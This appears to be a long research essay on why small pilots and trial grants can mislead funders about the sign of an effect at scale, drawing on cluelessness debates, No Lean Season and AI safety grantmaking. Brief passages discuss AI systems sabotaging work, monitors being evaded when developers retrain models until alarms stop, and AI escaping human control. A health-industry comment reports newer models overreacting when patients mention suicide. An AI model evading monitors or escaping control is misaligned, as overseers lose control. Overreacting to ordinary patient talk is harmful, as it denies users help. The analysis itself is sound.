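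A rare harm can outweigh a safeguard's benefits if it is severe enough. For example, a safeguard that does 1 unit of good in an ordinary case and 100 units of harm in a bad one does net harm once bad cases exceed about 1%. If the true rate is 3%, it does about 2 units of net harm per case on average, yet a pilot of 20 cases has a 54% chance of including no bad cases. A rollout to 1,000 cases would produce about 30. More small trials would help detect this kind of harm, but not harms caused by scaling up itself.

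The 14% figure also assumes that observers notice every bad event and that the cases are independent. If observers notice only half of the bad events, the limit rises to about 28%. If all 20 cases involve the same AI model and the harm comes from a flaw in that model, the pilot provides evidence closer to that of one case than of 20, and one case with no bad event rules out only rates above 95%.

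Assuming the worst rate that the data allow may lead to a bad decision, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns. The paper recommends using all the available information about the likely rate. With only 20 cases, the estimate depends mostly on that other information. Someone who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect a rate of about 4.5% after 20 cases without a bad event, and would reject the safeguard described above. Someone with background knowledge equivalent to one bad event in 1,000 earlier cases should expect about 0.1%, almost the same as before the pilot, and would accept it.

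### From a good measurement to a lower risk

A larger sample reduces sampling error and makes rare harms easier to find, but it doesn't help a trial that measures the wrong outcome. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* explains that "hidden failure" can arise when a project addresses a problem with little bearing on catastrophe, uses a solution that doesn't solve the problem, or is poorly executed. One of its examples is technically novel but unhelpful research on the inner workings of AI models. A business with a bad product can see that it is losing money, but AI safety has no comparable market signal to expose a popular project that is useless or harmful.

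In a comment on that post, someone who uses language models in the health industry said they were stuck with older models because newer ones overreacted whenever a patient mentioned suicide. Yet the newer models seemed better aligned in evaluations. This is one user's complaint and may not be typical. But a pilot that scored the models only on those evaluations would have recorded an improvement and missed the overreactions.

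The distance between a measurement and the risk of catastrophe is easier to judge with a concrete chain. Take a hypothetical tool that monitors AI systems at work inside a company. In the pilot, it catches more of the sabotage attempts that testers have planted. Each later step could reverse the effect:

| Step | Intended effect | How the sign could flip |
|---|---|---|
| From planted to real sabotage | The tool also catches attempts that nobody planted | Developers retrain the AI until the alarms stop, leaving the kinds of sabotage that the tool misses |
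| From real sabotage to the company's overall safety | Fewer dangerous actions succeed | Staff trust the tool and drop other checks that caught more |
| From the company's safety to the risk of AI takeover | AI systems get fewer chances to escape human control | The company feels safe enough to deploy more capable models sooner, and rivals hurry to keep up |
| From the risk of takeover to the risk of any catastrophe | The world has one less way to go badly wrong | The faster race leads to war between great powers, or a small group uses obedient AI to seize power |

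In a careful pilot, the company could look for problems early in this chain. It could compare the tool's results with any sabotage found by other means and record whether staff abandon their other checks. But a trial in one department is unlikely to provoke rival companies or governments, so it would provide little evidence about races, wars and seizures of power.

Suppose that each of the four steps has a 90% chance of preserving the direction of the effect and otherwise reverses it, independently of the other steps. A pilot that measured the tool's performance on planted sabotage perfectly would then give the correct direction for the tool's effect on catastrophe about 70% of the time (two reversals cancel out). With the 31% error rate from the engineers' course, that would fall to 58%. These figures are only illustrative, because real effects follow many paths at once and differ in size.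 Still, raising the 70% would require studying the later steps, since more data on planted sabotage would not change it.

### Consequences that nobody has thought of

The table lists only dangers that somebody has already imagined. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is concerned with what such lists leave out. He uses "unawareness" to mean that some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and that people can picture others only vaguely. People can weigh two familiar outcomes against each other without knowing which will happen, but they can't weigh an outcome they haven't conceived of.

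DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other. His argument has three premises. To prefer an action because of its total consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all those consequences, would rank it higher. A person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such grounds. Everyone's understanding of effects on the whole future is that coarse. DiGiovanni does not recommend inaction, which also has unknown consequences, and he thinks that values such as honesty and compassion can still guide people.

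To make this precise, he replaces the single expected value of an action with a set of expected values, one for each way of filling in the details that is consistent with the evidence. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of those ways.

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from causing disaster even if they have bad goals. In one pair of calculations, control work lowers the chance of a future dominated by such AIs by 2 percentage points, and he gives that future a value of 0.7. The net value of control work is +0.0058 if a future shaped by relatively benevolent humans is worth 2.0, but −0.0122 if that human future is worth 0.2. In another pair, the value of each future stays fixed and the chance of AI domination falls by 0.2 percentage points. The net value is +0.0010 if all of that probability shifts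 to the benevolent human future, but −0.0003 if most of it shifts to possibilities outside his main categories.

DiGiovanni admits that he made up the numbers, and says that nothing would justify narrower ranges. In his example, even if a pilot could measure the fall in takeover risk exactly, the total effect could still be good or bad.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out on average, because the considerations people have found are not a fair sample. They reflect what people find interesting and whom they talk to. Each new discovery should also change beliefs about what remains undiscovered, so there is no reason to expect the unknown benefits and harms to stay exactly balanced.

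West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, offers a more substantial challenge. He argues that people often have the relevant facts but have not yet worked out what they imply. If they tend to think of the most important considerations first, later ones will matter less and less, and they can estimate how far their view is still likely to move. West derives a limit on the chance that further thought would reverse a preference:

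P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

Here v is the current estimate of one action's advantage over another, and R is the total squared change the person expects in that estimate. If v is twice the square root of R, the chance of reversal is at most 20%. This limit covers only what a person could work out from the information they already have, and West accepts that this information may be poor. A pilot can improve that information, at least for nearby effects.

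West also questions how often unforeseen considerations have reversed judgments about whether earlier work helps or harms. DiGiovanni had cited early efforts to raise awareness of AI risk as work that once seemed robustly good. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, a question to DiGiovanni, West guessed that most of the people involved had been unsure all along whether those efforts would help. If so, they misjudged a danger they already knew about, and a pilot can sometimes correct that kind of error.

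The debate remains open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays, and that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence that the argument is sound. The argument is also limited in scope, because DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare actions when they understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar situations. A large enough trial could therefore still show whether the course makes engineers more willing to report faults. If the argument is right, however, that result would not establish whether the total effect is positive or negative.

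### Which surprises a pilot can turn up

People discover unforeseen effects by acting, so pilots might seem the natural remedy for unawareness. *The Learning Trap*, another entry in the competition, tests this idea with simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code. The software engineer who submitted it disclosed this and says he reproduced the results.

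In one simulation, an agent chooses among ten interventions, about half of them harmful, and a safe option with zero value. It receives noisy feedback on whatever it tries. An agent that acted only when even its most pessimistic estimate was positive never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. An agent that picked at random among the options it could not rule out did about as well as one with precise beliefs. In a second simulation, which gave no feedback, acting on a best guess was no better than tossing a coin.

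The third simulation comes closest to a pilot. An agent can stay in a familiar field, which yields 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar field either yields 2 units per step or does 50 units of harm when the agent first enters, and the agent then returns to the familiar field. Over 10 steps, entering is the better choice only if the chance of a good field is above 84%. Over 500 steps, that threshold falls to 9% because the agent has more time to use what it has learned.

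That result depends on a single visit revealing whether the field is good or bad. Suppose instead that half of the harmful fields look good on the first visit (a scale-only share of 0.5), and that the agent stays in those fields and loses 2 units per step. Entering now is then worthwhile only if the chance of a good field is above 60%. This holds however long the agent has, because a longer future makes a lesson more valuable but also prolongs the damage from a wrong one.

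DiGiovanni replied in the comments that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that determine whether an intervention helps or harms, and that nobody knows how much time remains to use the lessons. The engineer answered that the two of them disagree about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less so. The simulations cannot settle this disagreement because their designer decides what each visit reveals.

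A pilot can reveal an unforeseen effect if the effect occurs among the people being observed, before the pilot ends, and often enough to show up in a small sample. A trial of the monitoring tool might reveal that engineers move sensitive work to systems the tool doesn't cover. METR's follow-up trial of coding tools revealed something similar when developers refused to work without AI. Interviews and open-ended reports from participants are more likely to uncover such effects than a fixed list of outcomes.

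A pilot cannot show how rivals would respond to a tool they have never heard of, what will happen ten years later, or whether people have misjudged which kind of future is better. It may also miss a purely local effect. If the effect occurs at one site in a hundred, a pilot at 20 sites has an 82% chance of missing it.

A surprising pilot result should also make the funder less confident about everything else. In West's model, an unexpectedly large change in an estimate is a reason to expect further large changes. DiGiovanni likewise treats past discoveries that reversed an intervention's apparent sign as evidence that more remain to be found. A large surprise, even a welcome one, is therefore a reason to run another limited stage before expanding.

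## Why effects change when a programme grows

A pilot can measure the right outcome accurately and still mislead, because an intervention may have a different effect at a larger scale. Most of the evidence comes from education, health and anti-poverty programmes, where researchers have occasionally run a second trial after a programme grew.

### From a small study to a whole population

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, model the gap between what a researcher measures in a small study and what a government gets when it gives the same programme to everyone. In simplified notation, the two quantities are:

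Pilot estimate = f(1) · T + x + e − C(1)

Average effect at scale = f(N) · T − C(N)

T is the benefit the programme can give a typical person. The multiplier f depends on how well staff deliver the programme and how the people in the study affect one another. C is the cost per person, x is how far the pilot's participants differ from typical ones, and e is random error. The 1 stands for the size of the pilot, and the N for the size of the whole population.

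The terms x and e are faults in the pilot, while changes in f and C come from growth. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues divide these terms further and identify six sources of the gap. Some may offset others, and the model does not determine whether a programme does better or worse at scale.

Random error is a bigger problem when many teams are testing programmes, because the best result is usually partly due to luck. If ten teams each test a programme that has no effect and the standard error is 1, the best of the ten results will average about 1.5. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore want governments to wait until a positive finding is at least 95% likely to be true before expanding a programme. That probability is wp / (wp + a(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the programme works before anyone tests it, w is the power of the study and a is the significance level. With p at 10%, w at 80% and a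 at 5%, one significant result makes it 64% likely that the programme works, and a second, independent one makes it 97% likely.

Repeating trials in varied places can reduce both x and e, but small trials provide no evidence about f(N) or C(N). This is why repetition did not change the scale-only share in the earlier calculation.

The model is also limited in how it handles sign uncertainty, because the multiplier f is always positive. Poor delivery or bad spillovers can shrink a benefit to participants but can't turn it into a harm. Suppose a programme gives each participant a benefit worth 10 and costs 4 in the pilot, for a net effect of +6. At scale the benefit halves to 5 and the cost rises to 6, so the net effect is −1. The funder has wasted money, but the participants are still better off. To describe an intervention that leaves the world worse off in other ways, one has to subtract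 harms that the model omits. The table therefore adds two sources of change, thresholds and accumulating harms, to the published account.

| Source of change | What is different at scale | Covered by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sites | The intervention reaches people who respond less well, or badly | Yes |
| Less careful delivery | Staff have less skill, time or supervision | Yes |
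| Market and other spillovers | Prices, wages or rankings shift, and outsiders gain or lose | Yes for people in the study; the authors mention effects on others but do not model them |
| Reactions by other parties | Opponents find the intervention worth fighting | Only as something that weakens delivery or raises costs |
| Thresholds | A harm begins once the intervention passes a certain size | No |
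| Small harms that add up | The harm grows faster than the benefit | No |

### Who takes part and who delivers

Researchers have reasons to pilot a programme where it will work best. People who expect to benefit are easier to recruit and less likely to drop out, and journals prefer large effects. In the model, raising the rewards for large effects makes participants less typical, while raising the penalty for results that fail to replicate has the opposite effect. Anyone who pilots an intervention to persuade a larger funder has a similar incentive to choose a site where it is likely to work.

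Al-Ubaydli and colleagues give fortified salt as one example. Early studies found that it reduced anaemia, but a later one found no effect, probably because the early studies targeted adolescent women and the later one covered a broader population.

This kind of selection can also hide harm. Suppose an intervention has an effect of +2 at sites like the pilot's and −1 everywhere else. If 30% of sites are like the pilot's, the average effect is −0.1. This reversal is one of the easier ones to prevent, because a second small pilot at a different kind of site would reveal it.

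Delivery is harder to test in advance. Graduate students often manage academic pilots. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe them as "highly intelligent, highly obedient" and committed to the mission. The students' labour may not appear in the project's accounts, but a large programme has to hire people like that at market wages or manage without them. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, cites an education programme in Kenya that used short-term contracts. It worked well in controlled trials, but the benefit disappeared when weak public institutions ran it.

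Smaller school classes did well in a randomised trial in Tennessee, but Tennessee and California had different problems when they tried to introduce them more widely. When Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes, the average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not improve. California did shrink its classes, but it needed so many teachers at once that it hired more people with neither experience nor full certification, which reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many disadvantaged pupils. A pilot in a few Californian schools could not have caused this shortage of teachers.

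Poor delivery usually pulls an effect towards zero, but it can also make an intervention worse than nothing, as when everyone still trusts a safety inspection that inspectors no longer do properly.

### Markets and neighbours

Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for every school-leaver who goes to college. It could offer the subsidy to a random half of a small group and compare enrolment in the two halves. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2020) uses this example, taken from 1998 work by the economist James Heckman and colleagues, to show how an unbiased trial can give the wrong answer.

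Let V(a, c) be the value of going to college when graduates earn a wage premium of a and attendance costs c. A trial of a subsidy p measures the effect of raising that value from V(a₀, c) to V(a₀, c − p), where a₀ is today's premium. If everyone gets the subsidy, more people graduate, employers have more graduates to choose from and the premium falls to aₚ. The value then changes from V(a₀, c) to V(aₚ, c − p), a smaller increase than in the trial, so the national effect is smaller too. Wager and Xu report that in Heckman's setting, ignoring the change in wages makes the estimate wrong by an order of magnitude. With an error of that size, a trial that recorded ten extra students per hundred school-leavers would correspond to a national increase of about one per hundred.

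Even so, this mechanism can't reverse the effect on enrolment. The premium falls only because more people enrol, and if enrolment dropped below its old level, the premium would rise and attract students back. Many market responses limit themselves this way. A reversal would have to appear in an outcome the trial did not measure, such as the earnings of existing graduates, who get no subsidy and now face more competition for jobs.

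3ie describes a similar problem with a pilot that sent price information to the phones of some farmers but not others. The informed farmers could profit from knowing more than their neighbours, but they would lose that advantage if everyone received the same messages. School grades work this way too, since only 5% of pupils can be in the top 5%.

In a trial, harm to people who don't receive an intervention can look like a benefit of it. For example, a town might have 100 job-seekers and 50 vacancies, with half of the job-seekers receiving coaching. Without it, 25 people in each half would have found work. With it, 35 of the coached job-seekers find work and only 15 of the others do. The 70% and 30% employment rates make coaching appear to have a benefit of 40 percentage points, although the number of people in work has not changed. Researchers in France designed an experiment on job-placement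 help to look for this displacement.

Spillovers can also make a pilot look worse than the full programme. In a preschool study that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite, children in the control group gained more than half a standard deviation in cognitive test scores from having neighbours in the programme, so comparing the two groups understated the programme's effect. A phone network is an extreme case, because the first phone is useless until somebody else has one.

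### Harms that grow faster than benefits

A harm that stays at 5% of the benefit at every size will never change the sign of an intervention. The sign changes only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. In an invented example, an intervention does 2 units of good for each unit of its size, and its harm is 0.01 times the square of that size:

| Size | Benefit | Harm | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
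| 10 | 20 | 1 | +19 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | +36 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| 200 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | −300 |

At size 10 the harm is 5% of the benefit, and a funder who saw it might reasonably dismiss it. Multiplying the pilot's result by 30 gives a forecast of +570 at size 300, but the true figure is −300. Expansion stops helping at size 100, although the total effect stays positive until size 200. Between those sizes, a favourable evaluation of the whole intervention could encourage the funder to keep expanding it, even though each added unit reduces the net benefit.

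Harm can grow with the square of a programme's size when it comes from pairs of units interfering with each other. Ten units form 45 pairs and 300 units form 44,850, so a harm of 0.02 per pair gives almost the same totals as the table. In traffic, for example, each extra driver slows all the others.

If harm grows gradually, a precise enough trial could detect it, because the effect per unit falls from 1.9 at size 10 to 1.8 at size 20. If harm begins only above a threshold, trials below that threshold show no sign of it. Suppose each unit does 2 units of good and a single harm of 500 occurs once the intervention grows beyond size 150. Trials at sizes 10, 50 and 100 would all show an effect of exactly 2 per unit, but the total effect would drop from +300 at size 150 to −198 at size 151. A scheme that sends patients to one hospital could behave like this if the delays begin only when the beds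 are full.

Other people's reactions often depend on a threshold as well. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues observe that a small experiment can easily avoid its opponents, while a large programme threatens officials and businesses that have something to lose. They treat this as a delivery problem, in which the programme either spends more to overcome the opposition or achieves less. But opponents may also do damage that outlasts the programme, for example by getting a law passed against useful related work. The intervention can then do net harm even if its direct effect on participants never changes. Political backlash against AI safety campaigns would be an example.

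### No Lean Season

No Lean Season offered poor households in northern Bangladesh an interest-free loan of 1,000 taka, about $12, in the hungry months before the main harvest. The money covered a bus fare and a few nights' lodging so that one member could look for work elsewhere. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023, draft marked preliminary) compares the pilots with the version that later covered a whole region.

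The pilots offered help to 1,292 households in 2008 and 5,764 in 2014. About 35% of households would have sent a migrant without the offer. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the offer's effect as an increase of 25 to 40 percentage points, although their figures for 2008 are a little lower. Households that migrated because of the offer earned nearly 50% more over the following months and ate about 500 more calories per person per day.

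According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status*, the programme offered loans to 16,268 households in 2016 and to nearly ten times as many in 2017.

| Trial | Eligible households offered help | Increase in households sending a migrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | 18 points |
| 2014, offers to 14% of eligible households in a village | 5,764 in both 2014 groups | 25 points |
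| 2014, offers to 70% | (as above) | 40 points |
| 2017, original districts | 158,014 in all districts | 4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| 2018, original districts | 143,721 in all districts | 12 points |
| 2018, new districts | (as above) | None detected |

Chance could explain part of the decline. The 2018 estimate is statistically different from both 2014 estimates but not from the 2008 estimate. But the 2014 estimates are the better comparison, because the large programme offered loans to every eligible household in the villages it chose, and the closest earlier test, in 2014, offered them to 70%.

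Mitchell and colleagues think the main cause was how loan officers chose whom to approach. A loan helps most when someone wants to migrate and can't afford to. It does little for people who would have migrated anyway, but they are the safest customers for an officer who has to make a certain number of loans. In 2017, 85% of officers had an explicit target. Lending almost stopped once the total reached the planned 40,000, and more than a third of the households that had accepted a loan never received one. In 2018, managers dropped the targets and told officers to look for people who needed a loan to migrate. Lending rose to nearly 90,000 loans, but officers who made too few were still unlikely to keep their jobs.

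After the 2018 season, only about half of the eligible households in the chosen villages remembered being offered a loan. Most of those that remembered were likely to migrate anyway, such as households with a recent history of migration or several adult men. Mitchell and colleagues use these memories as a measure of effort, and calculate that officers put about half as much effort as in the pilot into people who needed the loan, and nearly twice that into people who would have gone anyway. In an earlier brief, *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, the research team (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) had warned that the administration a larger programme needs can limit its effectiveness even if the service hardly changes.

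This would not have been visible in the programme's own records. In 2008, 42% of eligible households took a loan and migrated, and in 2018, 41% did. Anyone relying on that proxy outcome would have concluded that the large version worked as well as the pilot. Only a comparison with villages that had no loans showed that most of the 2018 migrants would have left anyway.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. They could not match the survey to the lending records, and people may forget an offer that an officer made. To estimate effort, they also assumed that the large programme faced the same mix of households as the 2008 pilot. Under that assumption, halving the effort roughly halves the 2008 effect, which brings it close to the 12 points measured in 2018. Halving the effort explains less of the fall from 40 points, since it would still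 leave an effect of 20 points.

The obvious rival explanation was that thousands of extra migrants had competed for the same jobs and pushed out people from villages without loans. To test this, the researchers randomly chose a block of neighbouring villages around each participating bank branch and offered loans in all but one village in the middle. Migration from the villages left out was no lower than from villages far from any loans, and may have been slightly higher. The 2014 pilot had also given evidence against crowding out, because the effect on each household grew when more of its neighbours received offers. These results are good evidence that migrants did not crowd out their neighbours, but weaker evidence about workers who already lived where the migrants went, because the test counted departures from villages and did not directly measure those workers' wages.

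The population had become richer since 2008, but changes in household characteristics accounted for only 4% of the fall in the effect between 2008 and 2018. Heavy rain reduced the effect by about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Location mattered more, for reasons that are still unknown. The new districts bordered the old ones, and their households looked similar in income, education and history of migration, yet the loans had no detectable effect there. Mitchell and colleagues say the 2014 pilot offered a loan, while GiveWell says it offered a cash grant. The discrepancy probably matters little, since grants and loans had similar effects in 2008.

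Evidence Action, the charity that ran the programme, closed it in 2019. *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons: the poor results from 2017 and a break with the local partner over bribery allegations, which an investigation could not corroborate. Rebuilding the programme with a new partner might have taken one or two years, and the charity thought it had better uses for the time. It did not conclude that the loans had done harm.

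The same announcement describes an accident in January 2019, when an overloaded truck fell onto a shelter at a brick kiln and killed 13 sleeping migrants. Five of them were connected to households in the programme, and four of the five were boys aged 15 to 17, whom the programme's rules excluded. Evidence Action checked the trials from 2014, 2017 and 2018 and found no evidence that the programme had increased migration by minors. It is unknown whether the five would have travelled without the programme. If one such accident occurs for every 90,000 loans, a trial the size of the 2014 pilot has at most a 6% chance of including one.

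### How often a benefit turns into harm

In nearly all of these cases, a benefit shrank or disappeared. Results elsewhere look similar. Mitchell and colleagues list disappointing expansions in education, public health, microfinance and other fields, and cite a broad review by the economist Eva Vivalt that found smaller effects in larger programmes. None of the expansions described here turned a measured benefit into a measured harm.

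This record is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. Few organisations run a rigorous trial after expanding a programme, because it is expensive and they believe they already know the answer. 3ie quotes the charity behind No Lean Season as once saying that it did "not measure impact at scale" and was "unapologetic about it". When researchers do run such a trial, they usually measure the intended benefit among the intended beneficiaries, so harm to anyone else can go unrecorded. A $12 loan also has fewer ways to do widespread damage than an intervention that might provoke a government or speed up a competitor. This record gives funders reason to expect smaller benefits at scale, but it doesn't justify assuming a low scale-only share for AI safety work.

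A funder can also allow for the effects of scale by discounting a pilot's result. Before the 2017 trial, GiveWell assumed that No Lean Season would achieve 80% of the increase in migration measured in the 2014 villages where most eligible households received offers. Afterwards it lowered the figure to 40%. The 2018 result was lower still, at 30% in the original districts and about zero in the new ones. A percentage discount is reasonable if the only danger is that a benefit will shrink, but it rules out net harm in advance, because no discount between 0 and 100% can make a positive effect negative.

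Another way to model growth is to add an unknown change to the pilot's effect, and this change may be larger than the benefit. Suppose a pilot measures an effect of exactly +1 per unit, and the change caused by scale follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The effect at scale is negative if the change is below −1, which is half a standard deviation below the mean. This has a 31% chance of happening, even though the average effect at scale is still +1 per unit.

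A larger sample would not lower this chance of harm, as it would the 31% error rate in the trial of the engineers' course, because the pilot contains no error to reduce. If experience with other programmes leads the funder to expect an average change of −0.5, the chance of harm rises to 40%. With an average change of 0, lowering the chance to 5% would require either a pilot result of about +3.3 or enough knowledge about the effects of scale to cut the standard deviation from 2 to about 0.6.

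## Trial grants and the risk of speeding up AI development

Researchers compared villages that had loans with villages that had none and found that No Lean Season had stopped working well. AI safety funders cannot make such a comparison for race acceleration, one of the harms they fear most. Race acceleration means faster or less careful AI development caused by competition, new money, new talent or useful research results. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without a given project, and one small project usually affects AI development too little to notice. Trial grants are much better at showing whether a person or an idea is productive.

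### How a trial grant works

A trial grant is small and runs for a fixed period, often a year or less. When it ends, the recipient can apply again, and the funder decides whether to renew the grant, enlarge it or stop funding the work.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains 21 grants, all but one between $10,000 and $70,000. For several, it describes what would justify more money. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked for $150,000 and received $70,000, partly because nobody worked on it full-time. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who later criticized RLHF, could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if the site found a capable person to lead it. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, had received $20,000 in an earlier round and now got $70,000 to hire an engineer. Another grant went to the researcher Tegan McCaslin. Habryka had read only a little of McCaslin's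 work and planned to read far more before approving a second grant for solo research.

Most of these checks concern whether the recipient does good work. Habryka also considered harms, some of which would not appear during a small grant. When he recommended $25,000 for a research camp for newcomers to AI safety, his main worry was a serious personal conflict at the camp, which one camp could reveal. But he also feared that the camp might become the main centre of AI safety work in Europe without being good enough, which could happen only after it had grown. In explaining a $50,000 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he noted that very large grants can lead an organisation to hire too many people, lose focus and attract people who want to exploit it, problems that a $50,000 grant cannot test for.

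The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team previously made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a more formal procedure in *Our grantmaking process*. One manager assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers can add their own scores. The fund approves an application if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A negative score presumably lets a manager record that a project would do harm, but averaging can hide this warning. For example, two scores of +5 and one of −2 average about 2.7, which could be enough to pass. The fund therefore also tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of serious harm, especially work that might speed up AI considerably or make dangerous AI look safe. This screening happens before the grant begins, so it has to rely on argument rather than results from the trial.

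### Robert Miles's videos

One of the 2019 grants gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile, a popular computing channel, often passed 100,000. Habryka liked that Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem, kept it out of political quarrels and did not sacrifice accuracy for a larger audience.

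According to *Our grantmaking process*, the team was the first to fund Miles's videos, when other funders doubted the value of explaining the subject outside academic papers and long blog posts. It made the grant partly to learn whether the approach could work. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) then gave him another $60,000. The team now considers the first grant one of its better ones and says his work has reached hundreds of thousands of new people.

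The fund's 2019 explanation of the grant does not mention learning as a motive, set a target, or describe any result that would have led the fund to stop. GiveWell did much of this in advance in its forecasts for the reading-glasses trial. Without something similar, outsiders can't tell whether the results changed the fund's decision, even though the grant looks like a successful pilot. Even if the videos were good, the first stage had no value as information if the fund would have renewed the grant regardless of the results.

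Measuring the videos' effect is also difficult. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch later ranked AI safety video-makers by viewing time per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and for how accurate and relevant the message was. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewing time is the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. While preparing the ranking, one of the two asked about 50 people about AI safety video-makers, and says that all of them mentioned Miles first. That is good evidence of his reputation among those people, but it doesn't show whether any viewers became fascinated by AI and went to work on making it more powerful. Miles wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was an interesting field with jobs, and some of them could have ended up in either kind of career. There is no sign that the videos led many people to work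 on making AI more powerful, but view counts would not have revealed it.

### Learning from a failed trial

A trial can also fail without teaching anyone much. In 2022, a Harvard student group that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, changed the format of its reading group on *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. The organisers had previously assigned each person to a small group with a leader and a fixed time. After the change, people could choose each week between two large meetings with free pizza.

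| Share of people who signed up | Assigned groups | Open meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Came to the first meeting | about 60% | about 20% |
| Finished the course | about 15% | about 10% |

The organisers concluded that people stay away when nobody is expecting them personally. First-week attendance supports this. About 50 people signed up for the new format and roughly ten came, whereas 30 would have come at the old rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the two formats ran in different terms and may have attracted different people. The completion figures are much less clear. About five people finished the course, compared with seven or eight at the old rate, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 22% of the time.

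The organisers held that people can learn from such an experiment only if they try to run it well, then work out what they learned and share it. The organisers had often seen groups justify a programme by its information value and then put little effort into it. If such a programme fails, nobody knows whether the idea or the execution was at fault. If it succeeds anyway, that is encouraging, because a better version might do better still. Sharing matters because people publish their successes more readily than their failures, so other groups repeat the same mistakes.

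Both conditions also apply to AI safety grants. But the failure at Harvard was easy to notice because people didn't come. A project that attracts people, produces what it promised and does harm elsewhere would pass the same test.

### Small teams can do large harm

Venture capitalists can afford many failures because a few great successes pay for the rest. *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund's own approach to theirs, but warns that a bad grant can do harm, whereas a failed start-up usually costs an investor only the investment. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that a small team, or even a small funder, trying to influence the long-term future can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than the project itself. Investors look for "unicorns", start-ups that become worth more than a billion dollars. Kulveit says that funders of projects meant to influence the long-term future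 also have to worry about "anti-unicorns", projects that do enormous harm.

Keeping every grant small limits how much money a funder can lose on each one, but it doesn't limit the harm a grant can do. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants that cost 1 unit each. Two produce a net gain of 100 units each, and the other 98 achieve nothing, so the total is 200 − 98 = +102. If one of those 98 also does 150 units of harm, the total falls to −48.

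Kulveit also thinks the most harmful projects may be those that succeed by ordinary standards, where a competent team delivers what it promised but changes the world in a subtly wrong way. This is a serious problem for trial grants because funders tend to renew support for competent teams. Competence makes a project's effect larger, whether good or bad, so funders who judge only competence may drop projects that would have achieved little and keep the ones that could do the most harm.

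A grant's small size is thus a poor reason to check it less carefully. Habryka was comfortable giving less scrutiny to a $10,000 grant for a prospective PhD student, partly because it was the smallest of the round and partly because it seemed unlikely to do much harm. If Kulveit is right, only the second reason gives much assurance that the grant wouldn't do harm.

Kulveit stresses that he is not telling people to stop starting or funding projects. It is hard to check how often his warning applies. When someone discussing his argument asked for real examples, one reply was that it would be possible to list perhaps ten risky projects or actions, but doing so would cause controversy. The person who asked tended to think people gave this kind of risk too much weight.

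### Half a day at a time

A hypothetical funder supports 200 safety projects, each of which brings advanced AI forward by half a day, after allowing for the chance that somebody else would have done the same thing. One project might produce a result that AI companies find useful, and another might train somebody they hire. If these effects add up, the projects together bring advanced AI forward by 100 days.

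Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models. METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete half the time, was doubling about every 128 days on the estimate given earlier. At those rates, the acceleration would amount to this:

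| Measure | One project (half a day) | 200 projects (100 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.02 points | 3.8 points |
| Length of task | 0.3% longer | 72% longer |

One project would take a model that could otherwise handle one-hour tasks to tasks of an hour and ten seconds. Epoch's 90% intervals for the scores of four leading models released between September 2024 and April 2025 are 2.8 to 5.1 points wide, so the index would have to be more than 100 times as precise to detect one project's effect. Even the combined effect of all 200 projects is about as large as the uncertainty in one model's score.

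The growth rate depends on which models one counts. Epoch gives 6 points a year for models without the new kind of reasoning, compared with 14 for the frontier. After one year, the two trends differ by 8 points, about twice the effect of all 200 projects. Someone who used the wrong trend to predict progress without the projects could easily miss a real acceleration or see one that never happened.

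There is also a dispute about whether these numbers measure capability at all. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, so nobody can properly say how much faster AI is improving. A nearly straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's measure may show the same progress on different scales. Counting acceleration in days avoids part of this problem, because people only have to agree on when AI has reached a given level. But they would still have to know when AI would have reached that level without the projects, and they can't learn that from better measurement.

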